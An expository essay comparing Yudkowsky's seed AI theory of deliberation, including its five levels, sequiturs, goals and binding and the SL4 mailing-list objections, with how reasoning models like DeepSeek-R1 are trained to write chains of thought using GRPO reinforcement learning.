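# Deliberation in seed AI theory and in today's reasoning models

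## What was seed AI theory, and what did it claim about thinking?

Seed AI theory is a set of writings from 1998 to 2002 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher, described how people might build a machine that understands and improves its own design. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a long paper, gives the fullest statement of the theory. It centres on deliberation, which means thinking a problem through in a sequence of steps, much as a person does when talking silently to themselves. In 2024, laboratories began to release reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long run of intermediate steps before they answer. These models grew out of machine learning on large amounts of text rather than Yudkowsky's design, but on the surface they do something close to what he described. His theory can therefore now be compared with machines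 that at least appear to think.

### Where the theory came from

Yudkowsky never attended college (Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*), and he published his early work on web pages and mailing lists. In September 1998 he announced a half-finished text of 210 kilobytes (Yudkowsky 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*). Its table of contents runs from modules for particular domains through symbols and memory to one worked "sample thought". He released a rewritten version in May 2000 and told readers that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky 2000, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*). By the summer of 2001 he was sending people to another text, "General Intelligence and Seed AI".

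Yudkowsky's work on seed AI had a practical aim. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he wanted to bring about the Singularity, the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. He set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better. The plan called for a nonprofit to fund the work, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000 with Yudkowsky as a research fellow. The Institute published a companion text, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on how to give such a machine benevolent goals. In an announcement, *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky called the 2002 paper the Institute's "shot at" a general theory of intelligence. He put a draft online in April 2002, and the paper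 was published as a book chapter, *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, in 2007.

Seed AI theory's account of thoughts changed over time. The earlier version is clearest in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a list of engineering milestones posted in August of that year, in which programmers assemble and debug thoughts. They begin with a single "choreographed" thought. They decide in advance what the machine will think and which hand-coded symbols the thought will contain, then work on the general machinery until it produces that thought. Next come templates with open slots, which the machine fills from a store of symbols. After that, the machine's current mental imagery triggers a template, the template alters the imagery, and the altered imagery can trigger another template. Thoughts get the freedom of grammatical sentences only late in the programme.

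Yudkowsky expected the machine to run real sequences of such thoughts before it could form many symbols for itself, and he guessed that one could teach it tic-tac-toe at roughly that stage. The 2002 paper instead treats free, sentence-like thoughts as the typical case, in which the machine relies mostly on concepts drawn from its own experience. Hand-made concepts are only a temporary aid, which the machine should replace as soon as it can. The claim that rich concepts must come before thinking is therefore firmer in 2002 than it was a year earlier.

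### Why general intelligence had to come first

In the paper, Yudkowsky defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". "Recursive" means that each improvement makes the machine better at improving itself. On a mailing list in November 1999, Yudkowsky more concretely described an AI that understands its own source code, rewrites the code and the architecture, and then repeats this with the intelligence it has gained, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology.

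Yudkowsky calls recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI", which rules out writing a small self-improving program and simply waiting. An optimising compiler, the program that turns source code into fast machine code, can already improve software, but it applies a fixed set of routines and then stops. Running it on its own code would make it faster but no more intelligent. To get further, a machine would need to understand what a given piece of code contributes to its thinking, invent an alternative, and predict whether the alternative would do better. This takes the same general abilities that a human programmer uses.

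Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the improving for a long time. At first the machine would work only on small parts of itself, and only where the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. In a reply of February 2002, Yudkowsky (2002), *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, he guessed that 80 per cent of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and 10 per cent into making the result friendly. This explains why his paper deals mostly with ordinary thinking, even though he wanted a self-improving machine. He acknowledges that evolution produced general intelligence without having any, so a blind process can in principle produce it. He therefore defends starting with general intelligence as the best strategy available rather than as a proven necessity.

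### Five levels and a triangular light bulb

The paper's theory of the mind is called deliberative general intelligence, or DGI. Yudkowsky introduces it by asking readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb, at once and without reasoning about it. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges; other people may see a tetrahedron or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle.

Forming that picture takes several steps. Some process picks out shape as the relevant aspect of "triangular", rather than colour or the thickness of the lines. It then imposes the shape on the bulb, rather than giving a triangle bulb-like qualities. But a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so "triangle" is replaced by the related concept "pyramid". The pyramid is made of glass because light bulbs are, and its edges become round because sharp glass could cut a hand. Yudkowsky estimates that all this took him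 less than a second. He puts the speed limit of neurons at about 200 signals per second, which allows at most a couple of hundred steps in sequence, so the work can't be a long line of conscious argument. He explicitly offers the exercise as a way of introducing ideas and not as evidence, and people's reports of what goes on in their own heads are weak evidence anyway.

DGI divides the machinery behind such an episode into five levels, each built on the one below. The lowest level is code, which corresponds to neurons in a brain. The second is modalities, which are sensory systems such as vision. A modality is also the workspace in which an imagined pyramid appears. The paper calls this working content mental imagery, whether it is perceived or imagined. The third level is concepts, such as "triangular" and "light bulb". These are patterns that a mind abstracts from experience and stores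 long-term, and it can use them both to recognise things in imagery and to change it. The fourth level is thoughts, which are structures of concepts put together for one occasion, typically as a sentence or phrase. "Triangular light bulb" is a very small thought. The fifth level is deliberation, which consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design in pursuit of a goal. For example, someone designing a lamp might picture the pyramidal bulb, notice that it no longer fits the socket, and continue reasoning from there.

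Yudkowsky summarizes the middle of this scheme: "Modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented." Evolution or a programmer can build in the detection of edges and textures, because these regularities hold everywhere and there are a limited number of them. Nobody can build in a concept for butterflies and every other such category. In his example, the visual cortex has no built-in knowledge of butterflies; a person sees some, forms the category, and reuses it for life. The thought of a blue butterfly on a particular lamp describes a situation that may never recur, so the mind has to invent it on the spot. The division isn't perfect, since a belief is stored like a concept but is about something specific, like a thought.

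Yudkowsky considered skipping levels the most damaging single mistake in earlier AI, and he traced many of the field's well-known troubles at least partly to it. Programmers had represented a light bulb as a bare label in the programming language LISP and hoped that links to other labels would give it meaning. He compares them to engineers who want a machine to add but do not know how addition works. They would have to store every sum as a separate fact, and for two 32-bit numbers that comes to

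$$2^{32} \times 2^{32} = 2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$$

entries. A circuit that works on the individual bits needs none of them. He concedes that the comparison is partly unfair, and that it shows only what skipping a level could do, not that this is what went wrong with AI.

Yudkowsky's own paper also falls short of this standard. He writes that a builder would have to specify how a concept recognises and alters sensory imagery, find a representation rich enough for concepts to combine as "triangular" and "light bulb" do, and make it computationally feasible to learn such representations from experience. He suspects that the three difficulties multiply rather than add. The paper solves none of them, and he calls his account of concepts a "descriptive rather than a constructive" one.

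The theory produced no working system. When a reader asked in June 1999 whether he had started building, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that he first had to secure hardware to run the system and programmers to code it. Three years later, at the end of the paper, he still intended to build it once the Institute found the money. The *Seed AI* entry on the discussion site LessWrong credits him with the term, and an old revision states that no seed AI was known to exist.

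### Three kinds of claim

Nobody ran the design, so the theory has no results of its own and has to be tested against later machines. For that test, its claims fall into three groups: how deliberation is organised, what an AI must have before it can deliberate, and what machines would do better than humans when deliberating.

The main claim about organisation is that thinking runs in a loop. Thoughts change mental imagery, and the changed imagery gives rise to further thoughts. Patterns in the sequence can achieve things that no single thought does, such as breaking an abstract goal down into smaller ones. A person can notice the sentences of inner speech, but not most of the processing beneath them. A mind can also deliberate about its own thinking. Yudkowsky imagines an AI named Aisa that observes which of its rules of thumb get used and how well they work. If Aisa sees that extra computing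 power in some subprocess tends to produce useful thoughts, and then directs more power there, it has a model of itself that it can act on. He thinks such a machine is most of the way to using the word "I" legitimately. Testing these claims about organisation requires looking closely at how a reasoning model's steps follow one another, and at whether its remarks about its own progress change what it does next.

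The claims about what deliberation requires are much easier to refute than the account of how it is organised. Yudkowsky holds that a mind needs the right modalities, and concepts abstracted from what they provide, before it can have real thoughts. He warns against "pure" abstract reasoning, arguing that people know red conflicts with green because they have seen both. He also criticises what he calls physics envy, the hope that a single simple process will explain intelligence. One machine that plainly deliberates without these foundations would refute the strong version of these claims. The account of how deliberation is organised could still be right, because a loop of thoughts and working content may run on parts quite unlike the ones he had in mind.

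The expected advantages are differences of degree that need to be measured. Some come from hardware, since chips carry out billions of sequential steps per second and an AI project can buy more of them. Programs also do not get bored or lose their place in a long task by running out of short-term memory. Yudkowsky expected AI minds to inspect processes that human introspection cannot reach, such as how one thought leads to the next, to have a sense for code like the one people have for shapes, and to run several lines of thought at once. The most far-reaching advantage was recursive self-improvement. He called most of these advantages "potential" or probable, and warned that the strengths of ordinary software might not carry over to real AI. He was more confident about the outcome, and saw no reason to expect AI to stay near the human level for long.

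### Language models, tokens and chains of thought

Language models work quite differently from anything in the paper. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rarer one, from a fixed vocabulary of usually tens or hundreds of thousands. (The 2002 paper also uses the word "token", but for the bare LISP labels described above.) To write, the system picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A chain of thought is text that a model writes this way as intermediate steps before its answer. Given 17 × 24, for example, it may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. Writing the intermediate numbers can help because each one becomes part of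 the input for every later token. A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further to write long chains of thought before it answers, largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tends to earn a reward.

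## How was deliberation supposed to work, step by step?

Much of Yudkowsky's theory deals with what determines the next thought in the loop of thoughts and mental imagery. At any point, the imagery suggests several possible thoughts, and one of them becomes the next. A comparison with reasoning models has to start with this step too, because they also build a chain of thought one step at a time from what they have already written.

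### Thoughts and the imagery they change

Thoughts make lasting changes to imagery. If someone looks at a box and thinks "yellow box", the description stays attached to the box after the thought has passed, and later thoughts can build on it. Yudkowsky calls imagery an "active canvas" because automatic processes keep the whole scene consistent. Someone who imagines pulling the bottom book out of a stack doesn't need a separate thought for each book that drops. Whether a thought occurs at all also depends partly on how well the change it would make fits the rest of the scene.

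Mental imagery does not have to be visual. A person can reason about an object when all they know is that it costs $1000. If they then learn that it is red, they don't have to picture the colour. The concept "red" stays attached to the object and helps them recognise it if they come across it. If they believe that all penguins are green, they can conclude without picturing the object that it is not a penguin.

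A person can also ask "What if?" and work with an altered copy of a scene, then ask again and alter the copy. In Yudkowsky's account, such a scene is counterfactual because everything in it depends on an assumption the person strongly disbelieves. He did not want programmers to label these scenes "counterfactual". People can't nest them indefinitely, because they run out of short-term memory for what depends on what.

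### Where the next thought comes from

A person could think countless things at any moment, and Yudkowsky uses two kinds of process to explain how they come to think one of them. Sequiturs suggest candidate thoughts from the current imagery, and verifiers judge whether those candidates are worth having. Sometimes the suggestion almost entirely determines the thought, as when a hand lands on a hot stove. At other times many candidates compete, and the intelligence lies mostly in choosing among them. One verifier can judge the output of many sequiturs, and several verifiers' judgements of one suggestion can add up. The two kinds of process overlap in time, so verifiers may act on a suggestion while it is still changing.

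Suppose someone walking on a beach glances at a stone, and a background process finds that it matches their concept of a fossil. At first, this match is only a suggestion. Whether it becomes the thought "That's a fossil!" depends on what Yudkowsky calls resonance, meaning how the suggestion interacts with imagery already in the person's mind. It helps if the concept is rare or has proved useful before, if the person was already attending to the stone, and if fossils are relevant to what they are doing. A suggestion that conflicts with the existing imagery can be as interesting as one that fits it well. One that does neither will probably never become a thought. Unlike a suggestion, a thought keeps the concept "fossil" bound to the stone and moves the person's attention to that match.

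The first hint can take little computation and be unreliable. In an April 2002 email to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Yudkowsky described two groups of billiard balls. One process produces the impression that every ball in one group is red and that none in the other is. Another process goes through the balls to confirm it, and may use an entirely different kind of computation.

Even a hint that takes little computing to produce adds to the total, though, because the process that produces it has to keep running. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, considered a small piece of code that checks for conditions under which a certain concept would be worth trying. Such code is useful only if running it repeatedly takes less computing than finding the concept some other way. If each check takes one unit of computing and the conditions hold once in a thousand checks, every useful hint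 takes a thousand units. An AI trying to speed up its own thinking would have to make this kind of calculation for each sequitur it added.

Yudkowsky puts sequiturs on a different level from the similar-looking rules of thumb in older programs such as Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which was meant to learn when particular concepts were useful. The sequitur is the general machinery that produces thoughts of the form "X is a Y", whatever X and Y are. Anything specific to fossils or beaches is learned content that this machinery uses. He thinks earlier researchers confused the two because people can observe their own mental sentences but not the processes that produce them.

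The account is weakest on resonance. Yudkowsky lists factors that should matter but gives no rule for weighing them, so the theory does not predict which of two suggestions will win. He argues that evolution never had to solve the whole design problem at once and instead accumulated correlations that worked some of the time. An early AI could likewise miss many obvious thoughts, provided the ones it did have added up to general reasoning. This argument makes the task seem less hopeless, but it does not specify what a programmer should write. In 2006 Yudkowsky still considered the paper a "decent hypothesis" about human general intelligence, but he said he would no longer call a process complex unless he knew specifically how it was complex. The 2002 paper's account of resonance probably does not meet that standard.

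Attention links the thoughts into a train. After the walker thinks "That's a fossil!", sequiturs mostly concern the match between stone and concept. Likely next thoughts are "How did a fossil get here?", "It can't be, this is granite" and "Let me look again". The train tends to continue, but something else can interrupt it. If the walker finds no explanation, they can file the matter away as an unsolved puzzle and think about something else. A contradiction between two beliefs also becomes something to investigate. Yudkowsky expected that even the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", would not trap a sufficiently reflective AI permanently.

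### Questions, goals and knowledge goals

Questions and goals keep a train of thought on its subject; with attention alone, it would drift. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two: "A question is a thought magnet and a goal is an action magnet." A question is imagery with a gap in it, such as the unknown cause of a known event. Sequiturs search for beliefs that could fill the gap, and a thought that arose for an unrelated reason surfaces more easily if it happens to relate to the open question. A goal affects what the mind decides and does.

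Questions and goals also differ in what satisfies them. Any result of a football match will answer the question "Who will win?", while the goal of winning requires one particular result. Yudkowsky adds that stray thoughts are less dangerous than stray actions, so questions can spread through a mind much more freely than goals should.

He doesn't let a programmer create a question or a goal just by attaching a label. A question counts as real only if it changes which thoughts occur, and a goal only if it changes decisions and actions. Beliefs have to pass a similar test. If an AI really believes that all red billiard balls are gigantic, any red billiard ball it imagines has to be gigantic, and a small one it sees has to register as a violation of the belief. This test is useful for judging later machines because one can apply it from the outside, by checking whether a stated aim or belief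 affects what follows.

If a question matters enough to someone and the answer doesn't come to mind, finding it becomes what Yudkowsky calls a knowledge goal. The person can then reason about how to get the answer, for example by running a test, and act to get it. A knowledge goal is worth pursuing because of the goal it serves. Finding out why a machine broke is desirable if someone wants the machine repaired. Yudkowsky also allows for curiosity, where the expected benefit is that some of what one learns will turn out to be useful later.

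For the value of goals he adopts the classical definition from decision theory. If $U(e)$ is the value that an event $e$ has for its own sake, then its total value is

$$V(e) = U(e) + \sum_{f} P(f \mid e)\,U(f),$$

where the sum covers every later event $f$ to which $e$ may lead, directly or indirectly. $P(f \mid e)$ is the predicted probability that $e$ will lead to $f$. A subgoal is a shortcut through this calculation. Someone who wants to catch a train can aim to be at the station, and then aim to catch the bus, without thinking through the whole chain each time. The shortcut sometimes fails. If the bus arrives after the train has left, it leads to the station but not to the train, and there is no longer any reason to take it.

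Planning requires beliefs about causes, whereas correlations are often enough for prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent the storm, because low pressure causes both. A planner also has to compare alternatives, because a result that happens whether or not it acts gives it no reason to choose either option.

The best-known way to find a subgoal is backward chaining. The mind searches for a belief of the form "A causes B" where B matches the goal, and considers A as a possible subgoal. Yudkowsky treats this as one sequitur among many. The mind might also reason forwards from the available actions, and it may have several separate processes that search through different kinds of causal belief. An action that leads to the goal may still not be worth taking, because its side effects may outweigh the benefit of reaching the goal.

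Chaining has to continue until it reaches something the mind can do directly. For example, a writer can type any letter but can't directly set the quality of a paragraph to "Shakespeare". They have to get there through intermediate aims, such as spelling correctly and leaving out needless words, which eventually turn into keystrokes.

### How sure should a conclusion be?

A chain of reasoning is only useful if the mind knows how far to trust the result. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident that an object is blue and 50 per cent confident that blue objects are large. If the two beliefs are independent, the chance that both are right is

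$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25,$$

so the argument supports "the object is large" with 25 per cent confidence. (The object might be large for some other reason, which this figure leaves out.) But suppose that both beliefs follow directly from a single assumption, C, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that neither has any other source of doubt. A shipping label might state both facts, for instance, and the person might be unsure whether the label is genuine. Then the two beliefs are right together whenever C is true, and the conclusion has 50 per cent confidence.

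The mind can get this right only if it tracks what each belief relies on. Yudkowsky therefore treats confidence as a summary of all the uncertain things that support or contradict a conclusion, with each counted once no matter how many steps rely on it. If separate evidence then appears that the object is red, the claim that it is blue becomes doubtful in its own right, and the person has to track that doubt alongside the doubt about C.

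An expectation can rely on something that doesn't cause the expected event. Someone who hears a rooster may expect the sun to rise soon without thinking that roosters cause sunrises. Yudkowsky also thought that people may gain something by not reducing confidence to a number. Four independent assumptions at 80 per cent each give about 41 per cent together, which is close to a single assumption at 40 per cent. But the two situations feel different and may call for different checks. Since people also make well-known mistakes with probabilities, he suggested that an AI begin with two separate measures of confidence, one humanlike and one arithmetical.

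### Four ways a model can be tied to reality

All this machinery manipulates a model of the world, but a model can be coherent without corresponding to anything real. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes four increasingly strict grades of "binding" between model and reality.

| Binding | What it requires | Example with a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Parts of the model correspond to parts of reality | The model includes a bulb, a cord and a switch |
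| Predictive | The model gives correct predictions | Pressing the switch will produce light |
| Decisive | The model predicts the results of several given actions, so that the mind can choose the best | The lamp will be better for reading than the ceiling light |
| Manipulative | The mind can invent a sequence of actions that leads to a future it wants | An extension lead from the next room will power the lamp |

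A sensory binding is easy to claim but hard to check, because the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's head. Success at prediction or manipulation is harder to fake. The name was somewhat confusing because Yudkowsky also used "sensory" for eyes and ears, and in his email to Goertzel he wondered about changing it to "correlative" or "correspondence".

The step from decisive to manipulative matters most when there are too many options to examine. With twenty possible actions, a mind can predict the result of each and pick the best. But a string of just seven lower-case letters already allows

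$$26^7 \approx 8 \text{ billion}$$

possibilities, and most real plans have far more parts than that. Trying them all is hopeless, so the mind has to work from the desired result towards the action. Where it has no suitable causal belief, it can make small changes and learn which of them bring the outcome closer.

### A lamp that will not light

An everyday example, which is not Yudkowsky's, can show how these parts would work together. Someone who wants to read presses the switch on a lamp, but the room stays dark.

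1. "It hasn't come on." Pressing the switch created an expectation of light, and the dark room violates it. Violated expectations are highly salient, so this suggestion easily beats whatever else the person might have thought.
2. "Why not?" The person's attention is now on the failure. This thought opens a question, with a gap where the cause should be.
3. "The bulb must have burnt out." A sequitur searches for beliefs that would explain a dark lamp. A damaged cord or a power cut would also fit, but dead bulbs have explained most of the dark lamps in this person's past.
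4. "There's a new bulb in the kitchen." The goal is light to read by. Backward chaining leads from light to a working bulb, and from there to the cupboard, so fetching the bulb becomes a subgoal.
5. "The clock is dark too." Nobody was wondering about the clock. A background process picks up its blank display on the way to the door, and because this touches the open question about the lamp, it resonates strongly and interrupts the plan.
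6. "Then it probably isn't the bulb." A dead bulb wouldn't stop a clock. Two separate faults on one evening would be quite a coincidence, and a loss of power explains both.
7. "Is it the whole house or just this room?" The person can't answer this by thinking about it, so the question becomes a knowledge goal.
8. "Try the hall light." This action will be informative whether or not the hall light works.

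The change of mind at step 6 follows from the formula for value. Suppose light to read by has a value of 10 and the walk to the kitchen has a value of −1. If a new bulb has a 90 per cent chance of helping, fetching it is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$. When the person sees the dark clock, that chance falls to 5 per cent, so fetching the bulb is worth $0.05 \times 10 - 1 = -0.5$ and the person should stay where they are. They need no special instruction to abandon the plan, because the subgoal's value depends on how likely it is to achieve the goal.

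### Theorem provers, planners and Minsky's layers

Thoughts 4 and 8 work backwards from a goal. According to Yudkowsky, many classical theories of AI, particularly in theorem proving and planning, treated a simplified version of this step as the core of human thought. A program that had only the rule that new bulbs fix lamps would plan the trip to the kitchen but infer nothing from the clock. Yudkowsky similarly criticized the rule that a mind should draw a conclusion whenever a belief's conditions hold, because applying it blindly produces a flood of useless conclusions. A mind also needs verifiers that check how often a belief proves useful, or whether its conclusion is relevant to an open question. Contradictions are another problem for classical logic, since a single one allows a program to prove anything.

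This somewhat understates what the programs could do, since researchers had built planners that monitored and revised their own plans as early as the 1970s. The more lasting difference is where the intelligence lies. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess match between Garry Kasparov and the computer Deep Blue. By his figures, the two played about equally well while Kasparov considered 1.8 moves per second and Deep Blue considered 2 billion. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is nearer 200 million, still an enormous gap.) Kasparov's knowledge of chess let him search far fewer moves. Yudkowsky concluded that a method isn't generally intelligent just because it can be applied to anything, as searching a tree of moves can. It has to reduce the computation needed to solve a wide range of problems.

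Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also wanted a richer account than chains of rules, but organized his differently. Minsky (2005), in *PART V. LEVELS OF MENTAL ACTIVITIES*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, describes six layers, from instinctive reactions through learned reactions and deliberation to three kinds of reflection. His deliberation consists largely of rules of the form "if the situation is X and one does Y, then Z will follow." A person can look several steps ahead by linking the "then" of one rule to the "if" of the next.

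Minsky is more explicit than Yudkowsky about how much searching a plan requires. If each step offers two choices, finding a 20-step plan means searching about $2^{20}$ paths, or roughly a million. Searching from both ends until the paths meet in the middle reduces this to about $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$, if the backward search branches no faster than the forward one. Guessing a few intermediate points can reduce the work further, and Minsky thinks good guesses come from commonsense knowledge and analogies. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of what makes thought tractable.

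Yudkowsky and Minsky use "levels" differently. Yudkowsky's are levels of construction, in which thoughts consist of concepts and deliberation consists of thoughts. Minsky's upper layers work on records of what the layers below have recently done. In his theory, reflection begins mainly when the usual methods fail, as when a person with an injured knee starts to pay attention to how they walk. Yudkowsky has no separate layer for reflection. "This isn't getting me anywhere" is just another thought, which has to compete for attention like any other. The contrast is less sharp in practice, since Minsky agrees that the boundaries between his layers are indistinct and that even simple deliberation may include thoughts about how much time to spend.

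They disagree more seriously about imagery. Minsky suspects that the pictures people seem to see in their heads are mostly an illusion, because they don't behave much like pictures, and he wants rules to describe objects without using pictures. Yudkowsky took mental pictures almost literally. In a May 2002 email, he wrote that when someone imagines a cat, a cat-shaped pattern of activity appears in the visual cortex, if you allow for how the brain maps the visual field.

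### Objections on the SL4 mailing list

Yudkowsky announced the draft on the SL4 mailing list in April 2002, and readers there questioned these parts of the theory. On 8 April Ben Houston, a student of cognitive science and neuroscience, objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the overall flow of human thinking is serial. Houston thought that it runs in parallel at every level, with only a few bottlenecks such as speech. He also asked why the account of thoughts didn't mention working memory, psychology's term for the small store in which people hold and manipulate information.

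Goertzel pressed both points much further. He was editing the book in which the paper would appear and building his own AI system, Novamente. On 13 April he told Yudkowsky that he still didn't know what "imagery" meant. In his experience, people sometimes move from one abstraction to another without imagining anything. He wrote that visual thinking suits calculus but works relatively poorly for abstract algebra, whose symmetries are unlike those of three-dimensional space.

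Yudkowsky answered on 4 May by defining imagery as working memory in the senses and in some other perceptual systems, such as a sense of number that doesn't depend on sight or hearing. As some evidence for such a sense, he had already described rats that learned to press one lever after two flashes or two sounds, and another after four flashes or four sounds. When they got two flashes and two sounds together, they pressed the lever for four, which suggests that rats can add across the senses. This is much simpler than algebra, and Goertzel had a real point. If imagery includes every kind of working content, then the claim that thoughts act on imagery is nearly true by definition. Yudkowsky's further claim, that abstract thought uses the same kind of machinery as perception, can still be tested.

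Yudkowsky and Goertzel also disagreed about whether people think one thing at a time. Yudkowsky had described a person whose mind alternates between finishing a paper and wanting ice cream. The person has six thoughts, starting with the need to get the paper done, then the desire for ice cream, then the spelling mistakes in section 3, then having used up the day's calories. In this example, the person follows two trains of deliberation, each with its own goal, but the thoughts come one after another. Goertzel replied that his mind didn't work this way. The first three thoughts seemed to him to occur at once, and he told Yudkowsky that only very hard neurological proof would persuade him otherwise.

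Yudkowsky wrote that at first he did not understand this at all. He then conceded that someone can want ice cream and notice a spelling mistake at the same moment, and maintained only that nobody can say both sentences in their head at once. This much narrower claim puts the bottleneck in language, roughly where Houston had put it. The concession does little to weaken the theory as a design for AI, because the paper already allowed a machine to run several lines of deliberation at once.

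A third dispute was about new concepts. Goertzel believed that creative thinking depends on taking existing concepts apart and recombining their internal parts, as Novamente was meant to do. His example was a newly invented class of mathematical functions, which he counted as a concept from the moment he thought of it. Yudkowsky considered it only a thought until the mind had stored and named it, so that later thoughts could use it as a building block. He doubted that human concepts form by mixing the internal representations of older ones, though he thought the method might be worth trying in an AI.

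Goertzel pointed out that both men relied heavily on introspection, and he suspected that each had observed his own mind accurately but incompletely. Yudkowsky accepted that his introspection could be wrong. But he argued that nobody can observe whether a new concept arose by mixing neural representations, whereas neuroscience gives some reason to think that people can observe the events he had described. This is a good reply about concepts, but it doesn't settle whether thoughts can occur together, because on that question the two men gave different reports of the same kind of event.

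## How are reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought?

Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about the machinery that produces the next thought, but both expected to have to design it. The developers of reasoning models used training instead. They took a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, and had it attempt problems with known answers. They then made the model more likely to produce what it had written in the attempts that reached the right answer.

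### From prompts to training

Language models could write out intermediate steps before anyone trained them to do so at length. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, divides the history into prompting, training and inference. Prompting came first. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitated their step-by-step format and did much better on reasoning tasks. Another group soon got similar results without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A third group sampled several chains for each question and took the most common answer. None of these methods changed the model, and the results depended on how people phrased the prompt.

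In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method for training a model on chains of thought. The model wrote a chain for each problem, and the researchers trained it to reproduce the chains that reached the correct answer. The improved model then wrote a new batch. This is already close to the method later used to train reasoning models, since the model produces its own training material and each chain is judged only by whether its answer is right. But STaR trained the model only to imitate its successful chains, while the later method also makes failed ones less likely.

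OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It had trained o1 with reinforcement learning but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explained how the company had trained it. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with the 79.2 per cent OpenAI had reported for o1. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), that September. An outside researcher called R1 "quite influential" in Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). R1 is still the best example of how the training works.

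### One turn of the training loop

The training loop starts with a problem and a reference answer. The model writes several chains of thought for the same problem, sixteen in DeepSeek's case. The chains differ because the model picks tokens partly at random, and one early difference can change the rest of the chain.

An answer checker, an ordinary program, then marks the final answers. For a mathematics problem, it compares the answer with the reference. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code on a set of tests. As Science News explains in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The checker does not grade the reasoning that leads to the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

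The next step compares each chain with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for chain $i$ and the group has $G$ chains, the chain's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the model writes eight chains and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct chain therefore has an advantage of

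$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73,$$

and each wrong chain has

$$\frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58.$$

The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the tokens of the two successful chains more likely in the contexts where they occurred and the tokens of the six failed chains less likely. It repeats this with new problems and chains.

The formula gives rare successes more weight. If a fraction $p$ of the chains is correct, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct chain and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. With one success in sixteen, the successful chain gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. With fifteen successes, the one failure gets −3.87. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every chain's reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

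The method can't strengthen a line of reasoning that the model never writes, so the base model has to be fairly good already. If it solves a problem on one attempt in ten, a group of sixteen attempts will contain at least one success about 81 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent if it solves the problem on one attempt in a thousand.

DeepSeek calls this algorithm group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.) For each problem it tries to increase

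$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of chain $i$ under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ increases the total when the advantage is positive, and lowering it increases the total when the advantage is negative. The "clip" term removes the benefit of changing a probability by more than a set factor at a time. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, making a successful chain more than 1.2 times as likely does not increase the total any further. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek kept both restraints loose. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, $\varepsilon$ was 10 and $\beta$ was 0.001, and the team replaced the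 earlier copy with the current model every 400 steps.

Every token in a chain shares that chain's advantage, so the method doesn't identify which step was responsible for a success. A pointless detour in a successful chain becomes more likely, and a sound first step becomes less likely if the chain later goes wrong. Over very many chains, steps that tend to help should appear more often in successes than in failures, so much of this noise averages out.

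An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written chain. DeepSeek found this hard with long chains, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The second network is also usually about as large as the first. In a test on competition mathematics with a smaller model, the older algorithm at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well once the researchers had tuned it. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computing and tuning, and the choice of algorithm matters less than the checked answers.

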